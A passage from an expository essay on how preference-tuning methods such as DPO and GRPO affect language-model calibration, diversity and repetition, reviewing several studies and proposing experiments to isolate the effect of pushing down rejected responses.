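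The DPO loss has a different minimum. Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The loss is lowest when

$$\sigma\left(\beta(m - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\right) = 0.6, \qquad m - m_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \frac{0.405}{\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the margin grows by 4.05 and A ends with a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.9997 when β is 0.05. The model's probability would match the judges' 60% only if β were 1.

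Xiao and colleagues call this kind of excess "preference collapse" and suggest that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. The example has only two answers, and squeezing needs at least three, so DPO can produce overconfidence without squeezing, and a poorly calibrated DPO model is weak evidence of it.

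If uncertain preferences are part of the problem, giving them less weight should help. *TUR-DPO* (2026) does this and reports better calibration than ordinary DPO. When harmless distractions were added to the prompts, DPO's ECE worsened by 0.02, while TUR-DPO's stayed within 0.01 of its original value. However, the weighting weakens the push toward chosen responses along with the push away from rejected ones.

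### Three losses on the same questions

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same questions for 1,600 steps each. On four of the seven benchmarks, they measured the model's confidence in its chosen label. On the other three, which cover mathematics and trivia, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was correct, and they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

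| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO and GRPO cause overconfidence, while SFT produces good calibration. The comparison with SFT supports this conclusion, but DPO and GRPO both lowered the starting model's ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays near 1. The starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests whether each method repairs calibration better than it tests whether each method damages it.

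The fall in AUROC after DPO comes almost entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without it, the average would be 0.811, compared with 0.812 for the starting model. Only about 6% of the DPO model's GSM8K answers were wrong, so that score depends on relatively few errors.

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, the DPO model was overconfident even in the tenth of its answers where its confidence was lowest. Its average confidence in those answers was 0.94, but it was right 52% of the time. In the SFT model's own lowest tenth, average confidence was 0.51 and accuracy was 57%.

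On the trivia questions, the DPO model was too sure that some of its answers were right and too sure that others were wrong, which is why "overconfident" can be the wrong description. Its confidence that its answer was correct was close to 0 for the bottom 40% of answers, but between 14% and 27% of the answers in each of those four bins were right. Its confidence was close to 1 for the top 50%, but only between 62% and 90% in each of those five bins were right. Its average confidence was 0.53, the same as its accuracy, so the overconfidence gap was about zero despite an ECE of 0.172.

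Such extreme values make confidence less useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that searches for documents only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the search rate only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the search rate from 2% to 84%.

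The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of lowering the probability of rejected responses. DPO differed from SFT in its loss and used half the learning rate. The rejected responses were also unusual. They were random wrong labels for tasks with fixed labels and empty strings for tasks with written answers. Lowering the probability of an empty string teaches the model to answer, but not which answers are wrong.

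Calibration also varies widely between models before any extra tuning. Xie and colleagues note that nearly all current models finish with reinforcement learning. Yet ECE on HellaSwag was 0.016 for GLM-4 9B and 0.357 for Gemma 3 4B, so something besides the type of loss must also affect calibration.

### Confidence stated in words

A model can have well-calibrated answer probabilities and still express too much certainty. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) asked a model to check its own solutions. Before DPO, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors. A version trained with DPO on forward reasoning flagged 44.7%, and one trained with DPO on backward checking flagged 46.3%. The paper suggests that preference tuning made the model more confident in its chosen responses. But DPO also made the model more accurate, and the remaining errors may have been harder to spot. Testing all three versions on the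 same wrong solutions would separate these explanations.

DPO can also teach a model to express less certainty. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) takes responses in which the model attaches a confidence to each claim and corrects those values. The corrected response is then preferred and the original rejected. According to the paper, training on these pairs lowers stated confidence in wrong claims and raises it in right ones. Both responses contain the same claims, so the model learns only from the difference in confidence. How training against a rejected response changes stated confidence thus depends heavily on what that response contains.

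### Diversity and repeated phrases

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer as the share of repeated samples that agree on it, so this measure also reflects diversity. An overconfident model's samples agree more often than they are correct. But the Olmo 3 DPO model's success over repeated attempts showed that concentrated predictions don't always remove useful variety.

The evidence of lost diversity is more direct for reinforcement learning. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that two models gave fewer distinct final answers during GRPO training than the original models did in the same number of samples, even on problems the models had not yet solved. They attribute this to the models concentrating on correct answers to other problems, an effect of raising the probability of rewarded responses.

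Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing "might make the model keep generating repeated phrases". The mechanism is plausible. If a model that has begun to repeat itself has a 0.9 probability of continuing the loop at each token, it has a 12% chance of continuing for 20 more tokens. At 0.99, the chance is 82%.

They have little evidence for this, however. They show two examples of degenerate text and say that such text was less common when SFT had included the rejected responses, but they give no counts. The rise in the top tokens' probability isn't conclusive either, because they didn't measure it on the model's own text.

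Repetition also has other causes. Welleck and colleagues' model repeated itself heavily without any training to lower probabilities, and their unlikelihood term nearly eliminated the repetition. Lowering the probability of the repeated words themselves can therefore reduce repetition.

### Isolating the downward push

None of these calibration studies isolates the effect of the negative gradient. *Know When You're Wrong* compares different losses on the same questions. The others compare a model before and after tuning, compare complete training methods, or test finished models.

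A suitable experiment would train copies of one well-calibrated SFT model on the same preference pairs, one with ordinary DPO and another with only the upward push. Deleting the rejected term from the loss would also change the upward push, because the DPO weight *w* depends on both responses. The researchers could avoid this by recording the weights from the DPO run and reusing them in the other. They would then compare checkpoints with equal accuracy, because a gain in accuracy can lower ECE by itself.

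Another pair of runs could test squeezing by pushing down likely responses in one and unlikely responses in the other, with equal strength. If squeezing causes overconfidence, pushing down the unlikely responses should make the model more overconfident. The test would need full-length responses, because the pushes largely cancel when both responses are single tokens. It would also need several values of β, since β alone can make DPO overconfident. Counting repeated four-word sequences in fresh samples from each run would also test Ren and Sutherland's suggestion.

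Two studies have already run parts of this design, but neither measured calibration. Tajwar and colleagues added a downward push to best-of-N training, and Zhu and colleagues trained separately on right and wrong answers. The entropy results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that in reinforcement learning, the upward push on right answers may be the larger source of overconfidence.
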